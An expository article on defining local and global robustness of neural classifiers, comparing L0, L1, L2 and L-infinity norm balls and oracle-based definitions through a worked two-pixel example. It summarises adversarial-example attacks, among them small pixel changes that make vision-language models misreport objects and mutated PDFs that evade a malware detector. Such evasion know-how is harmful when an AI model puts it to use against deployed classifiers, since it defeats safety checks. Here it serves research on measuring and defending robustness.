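# Local and global robustness of neural classifiers, and how to define the changes a person would not count

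## Classifiers, small changes and the norms that measure them

In machine learning, a classifier is robust if small changes to its input that should not matter to a person do not change its answer. Interest in robustness dates largely from 2013, when researchers found that they could make good image classifiers fail by changing a photograph so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Engineers now try to prove that particular classifiers are robust, and European law requires high-risk AI systems to be robust. Both require a more precise definition that someone can check.

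A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label out of a fixed list, such as the ten digits. An image, for this purpose, is a list of pixel values, usually on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). An image with n pixel values is therefore a point in an n-dimensional space, and a change to the image is a step from one point to another. Most classifiers compute a score for every label and then output the label with the highest score. If $f_k(x)$ is the score of label k at input x, the output is

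$$g(x) = \arg\max_k f_k(x).$$

In a neural network, the scores are the values of the last layer of units. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) calls each score the network's confidence in the corresponding label, though its definition does not require the score to be a probability.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two labels tie for the highest score. A change flips an image's label when it moves the image across that boundary, so the amount of change a classifier can withstand at an image is the distance from that image to the nearest point with another label.

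A very small case makes this concrete. Take an image with two pixels, x = (0.8, 0.6), and a classifier with the labels "bright" and "dark". The score of "dark" is always 0. The score of "bright" is

$$s(x) = 3x_1 + x_2 - 2,$$

and the classifier outputs "bright" when s(x) is positive. At x the score is 2.4 + 0.6 − 2 = 1.0, so the label is "bright". All possible two-pixel images together fill a square with sides of length 1, and the decision boundary is a straight line through it, from (1/3, 1) on the top edge to (2/3, 0) on the bottom edge. The first pixel counts three times as much as the second. Nobody would deploy this classifier, but every distance in it takes a line of arithmetic.

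### The discovery of adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested whether a network that recognises objects well keeps its answer when an image changes too little to alter what it shows. They took a correctly classified image x and a wrong label, and searched for the shortest change r that made the network give x + r the wrong label while every pixel stayed between 0 and 1. The exact minimum is hard to compute for a neural network, so they approximated it with L-BFGS, a standard numerical optimiser. The search succeeded on every image they tried, for every network they studied. In one experiment, they altered randomly chosen pictures until AlexNet, then a leading network for photographs, labelled them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps of an ordinary 8-bit pixel.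 They called the altered images adversarial examples.

Random noise has far less effect. On MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a small network's accuracy to zero with changes that averaged 0.058 per pixel. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors in the same network. Even with noise of size 1, which made the digits hardly readable, the network classified 51% of them correctly. The altered images also worked, in part, against networks trained on entirely different digits. At size 0.1, they caused error rates between 22% and 50% in those networks, while random noise of the same size caused less than 3%. A tester who finds no failures with random changes has therefore learned little about the worst change of the same size.

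*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, have the same problem as deep networks, so a model need not be complex to have it. In the MNIST results, one of the linear classifiers lost all its accuracy at an average distortion of 0.062, about the same as the small network. Zhao (2026) explains why in *From Approximation to Emergence*. If every pixel moves by ε in whichever direction harms the classification, the effects on the score add up. Suppose an image has 784 pixels and each weight is 1 or −1. A worst-case change of 0.01 per pixel then shifts the score by 7.84. If the signs of the change are random, most of the effects cancel and the typical shift is about 0.28, smaller by a factor of 28, the square root of 784. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$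 and Gaussian noise*, proved more generally that for a linear classifier with typical weights, random noise has to be larger than the smallest adversarial change by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of pixels. They extended the result to boundaries that are nearly flat close to the image, and presented evidence that the boundaries of deep image networks are nearly flat there.

More than a decade of work has reduced the problem but not removed it. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 networks trained to resist such changes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the most robust network classifies 93.6% of the unaltered images correctly, but only 75.28% under a standard attack that may shift every pixel value by up to 8/255. Vision-language models, a newer kind of system that answers questions about pictures in words, are also vulnerable. In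 *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) changed pixel values by at most 4/255 and got two of these models to report a different object in 33% and 38% of their trials.

### Why "robust" needs a definition

Robustness is commonly summarized as small changes in the input causing only small changes in the output. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) starts from this summary but notes that it doesn't specify which changes count as small, which output has to stay stable, or how stable it has to be. The paper separates the "robustness of what" from the "robustness to what". It notes that in computer vision alone, researchers have used the word for plain accuracy on held-out test images, for tolerance of blur and bad weather, and for resistance to attack. Two teams can therefore both report a robust classifier after measuring unrelated things.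 A technical report that the EU has adopted as a standard doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because it describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which, taken literally, no classifier could do.

The law has the same gap. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of robustness, but *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) observes that the Act never explicitly defines the term. On their reading, robustness covers accidental errors and faults, while cybersecurity covers deliberate manipulation. Adversarial examples, the core of the technical literature on robustness, would then mostly fall under cybersecurity. A contract or test plan that copies the word "robust" from the Act without defining it therefore leaves unclear whether adversarial examples are included.

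A mathematical proof requires an even stricter definition of robustness. Katz and colleagues call obtaining a specification a key challenge in verifying any software, including neural networks. For a proof, the specification must be a predicate, a statement about the classifier that is either true or false, and turning "robust" into a predicate requires three decisions.

A definition of robustness has to specify which label the classifier must keep. This could be the label the classifier gave the original image, or it could be the correct label. The second option requires a judge of correctness, usually a person, whom the literature calls an oracle. If people would call the two-pixel image dark, a classifier that kept the label "bright" under every small change would meet the first requirement but fail the second, because it would be wrong every time.

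The neighbourhood, which is the set of changed images on which the classifier has to keep the same label, is chosen separately. A result about one image must then be extended to the classifier as a whole. As Katz and colleagues point out, a check at one image does not necessarily carry over to images that nobody checked. Statements that cover more than a single input are called global robustness.

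### Four ways to measure a change

The usual neighbourhood is a norm ball. The change from the original image x to the changed image x′ is δ = x′ − x, with one entry for each pixel value. A norm measures the size of δ, and the norm ball of radius ε around x contains every image whose change has size at most ε. Huang, Kroening and colleagues remark in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that this size would ideally match how different two images look to a person. In practice, researchers mostly use one of four simple formulas.

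| Norm | Formula | What it measures | Ball around a two-pixel image |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of i with $\delta_i \neq 0$ | how many pixel values changed | for radius 1, a cross: the horizontal and the vertical line through x |
| L1 | $\sum_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert$ | the total amount of change | a diamond, with its corners straight above, below, left and right of x |
| L2 | $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$ | the straight-line length of the step | a disc |
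| L-infinity | $\max_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert$ | the largest change to any one value | a square with horizontal and vertical sides |

Suppose the first pixel falls by 0.3 and the second by 0.1. This change has size 2 in L0, 0.4 in L1, 0.316 in L2 and 0.3 in L-infinity. The L-infinity size of any change is at most its L2 size, which is at most its L1 size, so at equal radius the diamond lies inside the disc and the disc inside the square. With three pixels, the diamond becomes an octahedron, the disc a solid ball and the square a cube. With more pixels, they become higher-dimensional versions of these shapes.

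These shapes differ greatly in high dimensions. An L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 around an MNIST digit allows all 784 pixels to change by 0.1 at once. That change has an L2 size of 2.8 and an L1 size of 78.4. An L0 ball instead limits how many values may change but not by how much, so a single pixel may go from black to white. Huang and colleagues show a photograph of a green traffic light that a network classifies as red after a change to one pixel.

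Strictly speaking, L0 is not a norm, though it is still called one. Doubling a change should double its norm, but the number of changed pixels stays the same. L0 does obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, although Huang and colleagues mistakenly say that it doesn't.

### One image, four distances

The point x = (0.8, 0.6) has a score of 1.0. A change δ alters the score by 3δ₁ + δ₂, so it reaches the boundary when this sum equals −1. For a given radius ε, the largest possible fall in the score depends on the norm.

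Under L-infinity both pixels can drop by ε at once, which lowers the score by 3ε + ε = 4ε. Under L2 the step can have length at most ε, and it lowers the score most when it points directly against the weights (3, 1). The score then falls by ε times the length of the weight vector, which is √(9 + 1) = √10 ≈ 3.16. Under L1 the changes to the two pixels can total at most ε. Each unit of change lowers the score by up to 3 in the first pixel but only 1 in the second, so the largest fall is 3ε, from changing the first pixel alone. Setting each fall equal to 1 gives the distances.

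| Norm | Distance from x to the boundary | Closest image on the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 1/4 = 0.25 | (0.55, 0.35) |
| L2 | 1/√10 ≈ 0.316 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| L1 | 1/3 ≈ 0.333 | (0.467, 0.6) |
| L0 | 1 pixel | any image (x₁, 0.6) with x₁ = 0.467 |

In the L0 row, the changed pixel has to be the first one. Turning the second pixel fully black still leaves a score of 0.4, and the value that would flip the label, −0.4, is outside the allowed range of 0 to 1. This range doesn't affect the other three distances, since their closest images all lie within it.

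The same reasoning works for any linear classifier with weight vector w. Franceschi and colleagues derive the distance by growing a ball around x until it first touches the boundary, and arrive at

$$\text{distance in } L_p = \frac{\lvert s(x)\rvert}{\lVert w\rVert_q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

The norm in the denominator is called the dual norm. For changes measured in L-infinity, it is the L1 norm of the weights (here 3 + 1). For L1 it is their L-infinity norm (here 3), and for L2 it is their L2 norm. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives a formula for the closest boundary point, and that formula reproduces the L-infinity and L2 entries in the right-hand column.

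The choice of norm also affects how the smallest change is spread across the pixels. The closest image under L-infinity changes both pixels by the same amount, while the closest under L1 changes only the first. Franceschi and colleagues saw this pattern on VGG-19, a deep network for photographs, where the smallest adversarial changes were spread over all the pixels under norms close to L-infinity and concentrated on a few pixels under norms close to L1.

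The same classifier therefore has four different distances to its boundary at one image, depending on the norm. The claim that it keeps the label "bright" under every change of size up to 0.3 is true in L2 and L1 but false in L-infinity, where the image (0.5, 0.3) lies within the radius and has a score of −0.2. A claim that gives the radius without the norm cannot be checked, and Zhao counts both as part of the robustness specification.

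## Stating the local requirement with an oracle

People want a robust classifier to keep its answer under every change that a competent judge would consider irrelevant to the task. This requirement refers to the judge, called the oracle, rather than to a norm or a radius. Researchers use norm balls as a substitute because nobody can write a human judge down as a formula. A definition that includes the oracle shows what the norm is supposed to approximate.

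### The classifier and the oracle as two functions

Most early definitions of an adversarial example required only that a changed input x′ get a different label from x and that the size of the change stay below some ε. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, objected that this omits what makes the new label a mistake, which is that a person would still give x′ the old label and might not notice the change at all.

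Their own definition uses two functions. The trained classifier is f₁. The oracle is f₂, a decision process that produces the true labels for one particular task and makes no random errors. For images it is often a group of human annotators. Both functions work in two stages:

$$f_1 = c_1 \circ g_1, \qquad f_2 = c_2 \circ g_2.$$

Here g₁ and g₂ extract features from the input, and c₁ and c₂ turn those features into a label by a simple rule. In a deep network, g₁ is every layer before the last. For people, Wang and colleagues appeal to neuroscience, which describes object recognition as a series of re-representations of the image followed by a simple decision.

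The split lets the oracle have a distance of its own, d₂, which compares features instead of pixels. Someone who is deciding whether a digit is a 0 pays no attention to the background, so two images that differ only there are at distance zero. An input x′ is then an adversarial example for x if

$$f_1(x) \neq f_1(x'), \qquad d_2\big(g_2(x), g_2(x')\big) < \delta_2, \qquad f_2(x) = f_2(x').$$

In words, the classifier gives the two inputs different labels, but the oracle finds them very similar (δ₂ is a small positive number) and gives them the same label.

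Suppose people act as the oracle for the two-pixel classifier and call an image "bright" when x₁ + x₂ is at least 1 and "dark" otherwise. The classifier, however, weights the first pixel three times as heavily as the second. It gives the image (0.6, 0.6) a score of 0.4 and labels it "bright". Moving 0.3 of brightness from the first pixel to the second gives (0.3, 0.9). The total is still 1.2, so if the oracle uses only total brightness, the distance d₂ is zero and the oracle's label is still "bright". The classifier's score drops to −0.2, so it labels the new image "dark". All three conditions hold, although each pixel changed by 0.3.

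### Strong-robustness and the unnecessary feature

Wang and colleagues call a classifier strong-robust if it almost always gives the same label to two inputs that the oracle finds similar and labels alike. For such a pair, the probability that f₁ gives both inputs the same label has to exceed 1 − η, where η is a small permitted failure rate. Their main theorem says that this is the case if and only if inputs that are close for the oracle are also close in the classifier's feature space:

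$$d_2\big(g_2(x), g_2(x')\big) < \delta_2 \;\Rightarrow\; d_1\big(g_1(x), g_1(x')\big) < \delta_1.$$

The two-pixel classifier violates this requirement because moving brightness from one pixel to the other has zero distance under the oracle but changes the classifier's score considerably.

According to a corollary by Wang and colleagues, a single unnecessary feature, one that the classifier extracts and the oracle ignores, is enough to destroy strong-robustness, however accurate the classifier is. In their example, the oracle needs one feature, and the classifier uses that feature and a second. The two features rise and fall together in the data, so the classifier gets every test input right. An attacker who changes only the second feature does not affect the oracle's label, but can push the input across the classifier's boundary. This would also explain why the altered digits of Szegedy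 and colleagues worked against networks trained on other digits. If different networks pick up similar unnecessary features, the same change will cause errors in all of them.

The proof does not fully support the theorem. The "only if" half assumes that inputs far apart in the classifier's feature space get different labels, but they can get the same label if the classifier extracts a useless feature and then gives it no weight. The "if" half has a problem at the classifier's own boundary, where two inputs on opposite sides can be arbitrarily close in both feature spaces. Wang and colleagues treat such pairs as having probability zero, but that is wrong for any fixed distance. The argument still supports the diagnosis that a classifier is vulnerable where its decision depends on something the oracle disregards.

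Strong-robustness is also easy to achieve. As the paper points out, a classifier that gives every input the same label has it but is useless. A requirement of this kind therefore needs a separate one for accuracy as well.

### An oracle that runs the file

One objection is that nobody would need the classifier if the oracle were available as a function. Wang and colleagues answer with a case from computer security. To fool programs that detect malicious PDF files, Xu, Qi and Evans mutated a malicious file by genetic programming, a method of random variation and selection, until the detector called it harmless. Random mutations can easily break the malicious code, and the detector is right to call a broken file harmless. So to confirm that each variant was still malware, they opened it in a virtual machine with a PDF reader and checked that its behaviour, including its network calls, matched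 the original's.

This oracle is an existing machine, but it is slow and expensive to run, so people use a learned detector for everyday work and can keep the oracle for testing the detector. The same arrangement is possible wherever reliable judgements are too expensive to obtain for every input, as with those of a panel of medical specialists.

### Does it look different, and is it still the same thing?

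That test did not check whether the mutated PDF looked different from the original. The virtual machine acted as a labelling oracle, which determines which class an input belongs to, if any. A detection oracle compares a changed input with the original and determines whether the two look different. Wang and colleagues' definition uses both, since the bound on d₂ represents a change that people hardly perceive, and the condition on f₂ concerns the label.

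The judgment of whether two inputs look alike can disagree with the judgment of whether they share a label. A visibly darkened photograph of a dog looks different from the original but still shows a dog. Two-pixel images with total brightness 1.001 and 0.999 look alike to anyone, yet the oracle labels one bright and the other dark. Wang and colleagues observe that most earlier work implicitly assumes that similar inputs share a true label, which makes the condition on f₂ redundant. This assumption fails near the boundary between labels, and every oracle with more than one label has such a boundary.

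In security, whether a change preserves the correct label usually matters more than whether a person can see the change. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) describes a search for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes indistinguishable, and reports no compelling example. Subtle changes can help attackers deny what they did or go undetected for longer, but attackers can often succeed without them. Borji (2022) similarly argues in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* that a self-driving car should read a tampered traffic sign correctly whether or not a passer-by could see the tampering. Nobody watches the inputs to a system that checks millions of faces.

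Borji's definition therefore drops both the distance and the detection oracle. An input x′ is adversarial if the labelling oracle gives x and x′ the same label and the classifier gets x′ wrong. This covers rotation, blur and other visible changes that norm balls handle badly. Taken literally, though, it requires x′ to share only a label with x, so any misclassified photograph of a dog would be an adversarial example for every other photograph of a dog, and robustness would be the same as perfect accuracy. The definition still needs some neighbourhood around x. A detection oracle is one way to supply it, while the labelling oracle determines the correct label for inputs inside it.

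### Whose verdict counts

Wang and colleagues assume a noiseless oracle and leave noisy ones to future work. In practice, most oracles are people, and anyone writing a requirement has to specify which people.

Borji holds that a classifier should be judged against ground truth, whether or not it responds as people do. Borji would let experts or accurate physical measurements settle the ground truth, but not the average person. The distinction matters when people are wrong. Elsayed and colleagues, whose experiment Borji discusses, altered pictures so that people who saw them only briefly made mistakes, such as taking a cat for a dog. A classifier that answers "dog" for such a picture is right if those viewers' responses define the label, but if ground truth defines it, the classifier has made the same error as the viewers.

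Borji's position seems clearly correct for a tumour or a malicious file, where the right answer does not depend on what anyone thinks. It helps less with a badly written digit. Unless someone can ask the writer, there is nothing to measure, and the right label depends on how people read the digit.

Experimenters often settle such cases by a vote. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed altered digits to a group of people and counted the label as changed only if more than 70% agreed on a new one. With this threshold, the label of an altered 3 counts as unchanged even if 60% of the group read it as a 5.

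In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) measured how often individuals agree with the majority. They generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two image classifiers disagree confidently, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels, with ten people judging each image. On average, two people gave the same answer 81.3% of the time, and the majority view of the other participants predicted an individual's answer in 85.0% to 86.8% of cases. If single answers were the standard, a classifier that always gave the majority label would therefore be marked wrong about one time in seven. These figures do not carry over to ordinary photographs, because the images were odd and participants could not answer "neither".

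The classifiers did far worse than that. All four were trained against L-infinity changes of up to 4/255, yet they matched people's answers only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about chance, on images designed to make them disagree with another model. Resistance to small changes did not make them agree with the oracle about the classes.

Disagreement among people also tends to cluster. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026) compares crowd votes with one annotator's reference labels for classes such as "cloudy" and "obscured", and finds that most of the confusion was between neighbouring classes. Although everyone had written rules, frames that the annotator had called "cloudy" received the vote "obscured" 59% of the time and "cloudy" only 21%. This is a problem for robustness because a changed image that nearly flips a label tends to lie near a class boundary, where judges agree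 least. The paper recommends making the classes no finer than people's measured agreement supports, which is sensible advice for a robustness requirement too.

Another response is to give up the single label. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that where experts persistently disagree, the spread of their answers is itself the ground truth. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) keeps single labels but penalizes mistakes less on examples that divided the annotators. Robustness definitions can also use label probabilities. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, describes a proposal by Pang and colleagues that compares the classifier's output at each changed input with the true probabilities of the labels there, and takes the largest discrepancy. A simpler rule, from *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and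 Generalization* (2018), counts a misclassified x′ as adversarial only if the original label is still the most probable one at x′, much like a majority vote.

### Inputs with no label

Some changed inputs belong to no class. Gourdeau recounts that in 1992 Baum and Lang had a learning program generate handwritten characters for people to label, and that people found many of them meaningless. Tramèr and colleagues give their oracle a special output, ⊥, for such inputs, and they require agreement only where the oracle assigns a real class. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses an extra label, 0, for the same purpose. Under its definition, a changed input can be adversarial only if it shares a class with the original and that class is not 0.

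Without an exemption of this kind, no classifier could meet a requirement to match the oracle everywhere. A digit classifier, for example, has ten labels, and none of them is "not a digit". With the exemption, however, the classifier can call a meaningless scribble a 7 with full confidence and still meet the requirement. Borji suggests that a model should not be confident where the oracle is not, but that is an additional requirement and has to be stated separately.

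### Three versions of the predicate

Even with the oracle and the neighbourhood fixed, "keeps its answer" is ambiguous. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the literature by what they compare with the classifier's answer at the changed input x′: the classifier's own answer at x, the true label of x, or the true label of x′.

| Version | Must hold for every x′ in the neighbourhood | What it needs from the oracle |
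|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | $f_1(x') = f_1(x)$ | nothing |
| Corrupted instance | $f_1(x') = f_2(x)$ | the label of x |
| Error region | $f_1(x') = f_2(x')$ | the label of every x′ |

A "corrupted instance" is an input x′ treated as a damaged copy of x, and the classifier should give it the label of the original. The "error region" is the set of inputs on which the classifier and the oracle disagree, and the requirement is that no small change moves an input into it.

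Papers use different names for these versions. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, call the corrupted-instance version "constant-in-the-ball" and the error-region version "exact-in-the-ball". But *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) quotes a definition of certified robustness that requires only a constant prediction around x, whatever the true label, which is the prediction-change version. "Constant" can therefore refer to the corrupted-instance or the prediction-change version, and only the first requires the classifier to be right about x. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that no universally agreed definition exists, so it helps to check the formula behind a robustness claim.

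The versions differ on the running example, x = (0.8, 0.6), with changes measured in L-infinity. The total brightness is 1.4, and lowering both pixels by ε lowers the total by 2ε, so the oracle's boundary is at distance 0.20. The classifier's boundary is further away, at 0.25.

| Radius | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region | Darkest image in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | holds | holds | holds | (0.65, 0.45): score 0.40, total 1.10 |
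| 0.22 | holds | holds | fails | (0.58, 0.38): score 0.12, total 0.96 |
| 0.30 | fails | fails | fails | (0.50, 0.30): score −0.20, total 0.80 |

At radius 0.15, the classifier and the oracle both label every point in the ball "bright". At 0.22, the ball includes (0.58, 0.38), which people would call dark but the classifier still labels bright. This is a success under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance versions, because the classifier's label hasn't changed, but an error under the error-region version, because that label is wrong for the new input. Tramèr and colleagues call such an input an invariance adversarial example, because the classifier's label stays the same when it should change.

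At radius 0.30, the ball also includes the image (0.5, 0.3), which the classifier and the oracle both label "dark". The classifier is therefore right, but this image still makes the prediction-change and corrupted-instance versions fail. It does not violate the error-region version, which fails at this radius only because (0.58, 0.38) is still in the ball.

Most people associate adversarial examples with errors where the classifier changes its answer and the oracle does not. Here, such errors appear only beyond radius 0.30. At 0.35, for example, the ball contains (0.45, 0.6), which has a score of −0.05 and a total of 1.05. Tramèr and colleagues call this type a sensitivity adversarial example, and *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes the two types as complementary failures. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) uses a stricter notion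 of adversarial change, close to that of Wang and colleagues, which counts only sensitivity errors. By that standard, the classifier is robust at x up to radius 0.30. The limit is 0.20 under the error-region version and 0.25 under the other two.

### What each version rewards wrongly

A constant classifier satisfies the prediction-change version at every input and every radius. The corrupted-instance version fixes this but requires the input's true label, which a test set already contains. Under this version, a constant classifier passes only at inputs from the one class it predicts, which make up 10% of a balanced set of digits.

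The corrupted-instance version still rewards a classifier for ignoring real changes. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) call changes that preserve the true label safe and changes that alter it unsafe, and they stress that the usual robust accuracy measures stability, not correctness. The step to (0.5, 0.3) changes the true label, so it is not adversarial under the paper's definition of an adversarial perturbation, but it still counts against the classifier under the paper's definition of robust accuracy.

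A perfect classifier can therefore fail the prediction-change and corrupted-instance versions. If the oracle itself served as the two-pixel classifier, it would fail both at x for any radius above 0.20. Gourdeau and colleagues give an extreme case, the parity function, whose label depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label, so a classifier that computes parity without error fails the corrupted-instance version at every input, even when the attacker may flip only one bit.

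The error-region version avoids both defects, since the oracle satisfies it at every radius and a constant classifier fails it once the neighbourhood includes an input from another class. Diochnos and colleagues recommend it as the default and treat the other versions as approximations to use when the true label of x′ is unavailable.

They show how poor those approximations can be with rules of the form "answer yes if all of these switches are on". Suppose the true rule involves 4 switches, and a classifier has learned a list of 100 that includes those 4. On a random input, about half of the 100 switches are off, so changing the classifier's answer takes 50 flips on average, which makes it very robust by the prediction-change version. But turning on the 4 switches that matter makes the true answer "yes" while the classifier almost certainly still answers "no". On average only 2 of those 4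 are off, so about 2 flips are enough to make the classifier wrong. FIND-S, a textbook learning algorithm, often produces lists that are far too long, so the case is not contrived.

### The cost of asking everywhere

The error-region version requires someone to know the true label at every point of the neighbourhood. For an MNIST digit and an L-infinity radius of 0.1, the ball contains more than 10^1,000 different 8-bit images, too many for any panel of judges to look at.

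Ordinary training data does not help either, because it may not contain the necessary information. Suppose that in every training image the two pixels have the same brightness, t. The classifier outputs "bright" when 4t − 2 is positive, and the oracle does when 2t is at least 1, so they disagree only at t = 0.5. Even a million such images would not show that they disagree at (0.58, 0.38). Gourdeau and colleagues used a similar construction to prove a theorem for inputs made of bits. If the data may come from any distribution, then except in trivial cases, no learning algorithm can guarantee low error-region risk from a reasonable number of examples, even against an attacker who flips one bit.

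*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) studies learners that can question an oracle about the surroundings of their training examples. Asking for the labels of individual nearby points is not enough in general, because even for simple rules like the switch lists, the number of questions needed grows exponentially with the number of bits the attacker may flip. It is much more useful to ask whether the classifier is right everywhere in the ball and to receive a counterexample if it is not. An oracle that answers this question makes robust learning possible for many kinds of rule, provided that it searches as far out as the attacker can reach. For a test team, this suggests having people look for misclassified images inside the neighbourhood instead of labelling a random sample of it.

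Most researchers avoid this problem by assuming that the true label does not change inside the neighbourhood, which Diochnos and colleagues call truth proximity. If f₂(x′) = f₂(x) for every x′ in the neighbourhood, then comparing the classifier's answer with f₂(x) is the same as comparing it with f₂(x′), so the corrupted-instance and error-region versions are equivalent. If the classifier is also right about x, the prediction-change version is equivalent to both. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) takes it to be normal for images and speech that a small disturbance leaves the true label unchanged.

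How small the disturbance has to be depends on the input. In the running example, truth proximity holds at x only for radii up to 0.20. As a rule of thumb, Gourdeau and colleagues (2022) suggest the corrupted-instance version for problems whose classes lie far apart and the error-region version for problems with many inputs near a boundary. Sorting photographs of cats and lorries would be an example of the first kind of problem, and grading cloud cover an example of the second.

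Most people write the corrupted-instance version into their specifications, and therefore also assume that the oracle assigns the same class to every point in the chosen neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood is a norm ball, that assumption depends on how well the norm matches people's judgement. Tramèr and colleagues call a mismatch between the two "distance-oracle misalignment".

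## Replacing the oracle with a norm ball: the norm, the radius and what is lost

A person can judge whether an altered image still shows a 3, but training and verification need that judgement in a form that a program can use. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write robust training as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

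θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, the loss L measures how badly the network does on an input with label y, and S is the set of allowed changes. The inner maximization looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the outer minimization looks for the parameters that make this worst-case loss smallest. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for the maximum by taking small steps that raise the loss and, whenever a step leaves S, moving the image back to the nearest allowed one.

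Moving back into an L-infinity ball takes one line of code, which clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. If S were "every image that people would still call a 3", someone would have to inspect the image after each step. Mądry and colleagues took seven steps per image when training on CIFAR-10, so one pass over its 50,000 training images would require 350,000 judgements. Even then, a "no" wouldn't identify the nearest allowed image.

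A solver that tries to prove robustness has to cover every image in S at once, and S is infinite if pixel values can be any real numbers. The solver can use a pair of inequalities for each pixel value, $x_i - \varepsilon \le x'_i \le x_i + \varepsilon$, but it cannot use a panel of judges.

The ball also replaces the oracle as the source of labels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* describes training on altered images as replacing the human labeller with a rule that copies labels from nearby points. This only works if nearby points share a label. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers, say that researchers typically choose the allowed set so that every image in it keeps the true label y. Choosing a norm and a radius therefore means guessing which images the oracle would give that label.

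The changes an attacker can make have to be limited in some way. Döttling, Grosse and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* that an attacker without a limit could swap in a real picture of another class, and a good classifier should then change its answer. They add that any particular choice of metric is somewhat arbitrary.

### What each norm permits, and the reasons for it

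An L-infinity limit lets every pixel value change by up to the same amount and doesn't limit how many change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives the original argument for it: digital images often use 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything below 1/255 of the brightness range. If every value changes by less than the sensor or the file can record, the classifier's output should not change. This is a good argument, but only for a radius of about 1/255. Even at that radius, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made a leading photograph classifier fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

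Szegedy and colleagues found the first adversarial examples by searching for the change with the smallest L2 length. An L2 limit is shared by all the pixel values. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), an L2 limit of 0.5 allows a change of half the brightness range to one value, or of about 2.3 steps out of 255 to every value. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) also distinguishes a shared limit from a limit on each pixel, but it wrongly adds that one value may change by more than the L2 limit, ε. This is impossible because the L2 length of a change is never smaller than the largest change to a single value.

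An L0 limit suits an attacker who can alter only a few features but can alter those completely. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, turned selected pixels of MNIST digits to full brightness until a network gave a label of their choice. They succeeded in 97.1% of attempts and changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average. People asked to read the digits correctly identified 95.3% of the unaltered ones, about 90% of those with fewer than 112 changed pixels (14.29%), and 71% of those above that threshold.

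This result doesn't make 112 pixels a safe L0 radius, because the program chose the pixels to mislead a network, not a person. Tramèr and colleagues show a 3 that becomes a 5 after a change to 20 pixels. L0 claims about colour images must also state whether they count pixels or colour values. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values differs, while a count of values could be three times as high.

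L1 came into use later. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) noted in *EAD* that attacks had concentrated on L2 and L-infinity, although L1 measures the total amount of change and favours changes to few pixels. The L1 ball is also convex, meaning that the midpoint between any two allowed changes is allowed. The L0 ball is not convex. For example, if only one pixel may change, the midpoint between a change to the first pixel and a change to the second is not allowed, because it alters both. Optimisation methods work much better on convex sets, so L1 is often used as a substitute for L0.

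*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) compares norms by how reliably images that are close together share a label. Among MNIST digits other than 1, it lists a 7 and a 9 that are only 3.21 apart in L2, and a 3 and a 7 that differ in only 63 pixels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that people can still read a digit after every pixel is randomly raised or lowered by 0.25, but this change has an L2 size of 7.0 and affects all 784 pixels. In L2 and L0, the noisy copy is therefore further from the original than a digit of another class can be. L-infinity orders them correctly, with 0.25 for the noise and about 1.0 for both pairs of digits.

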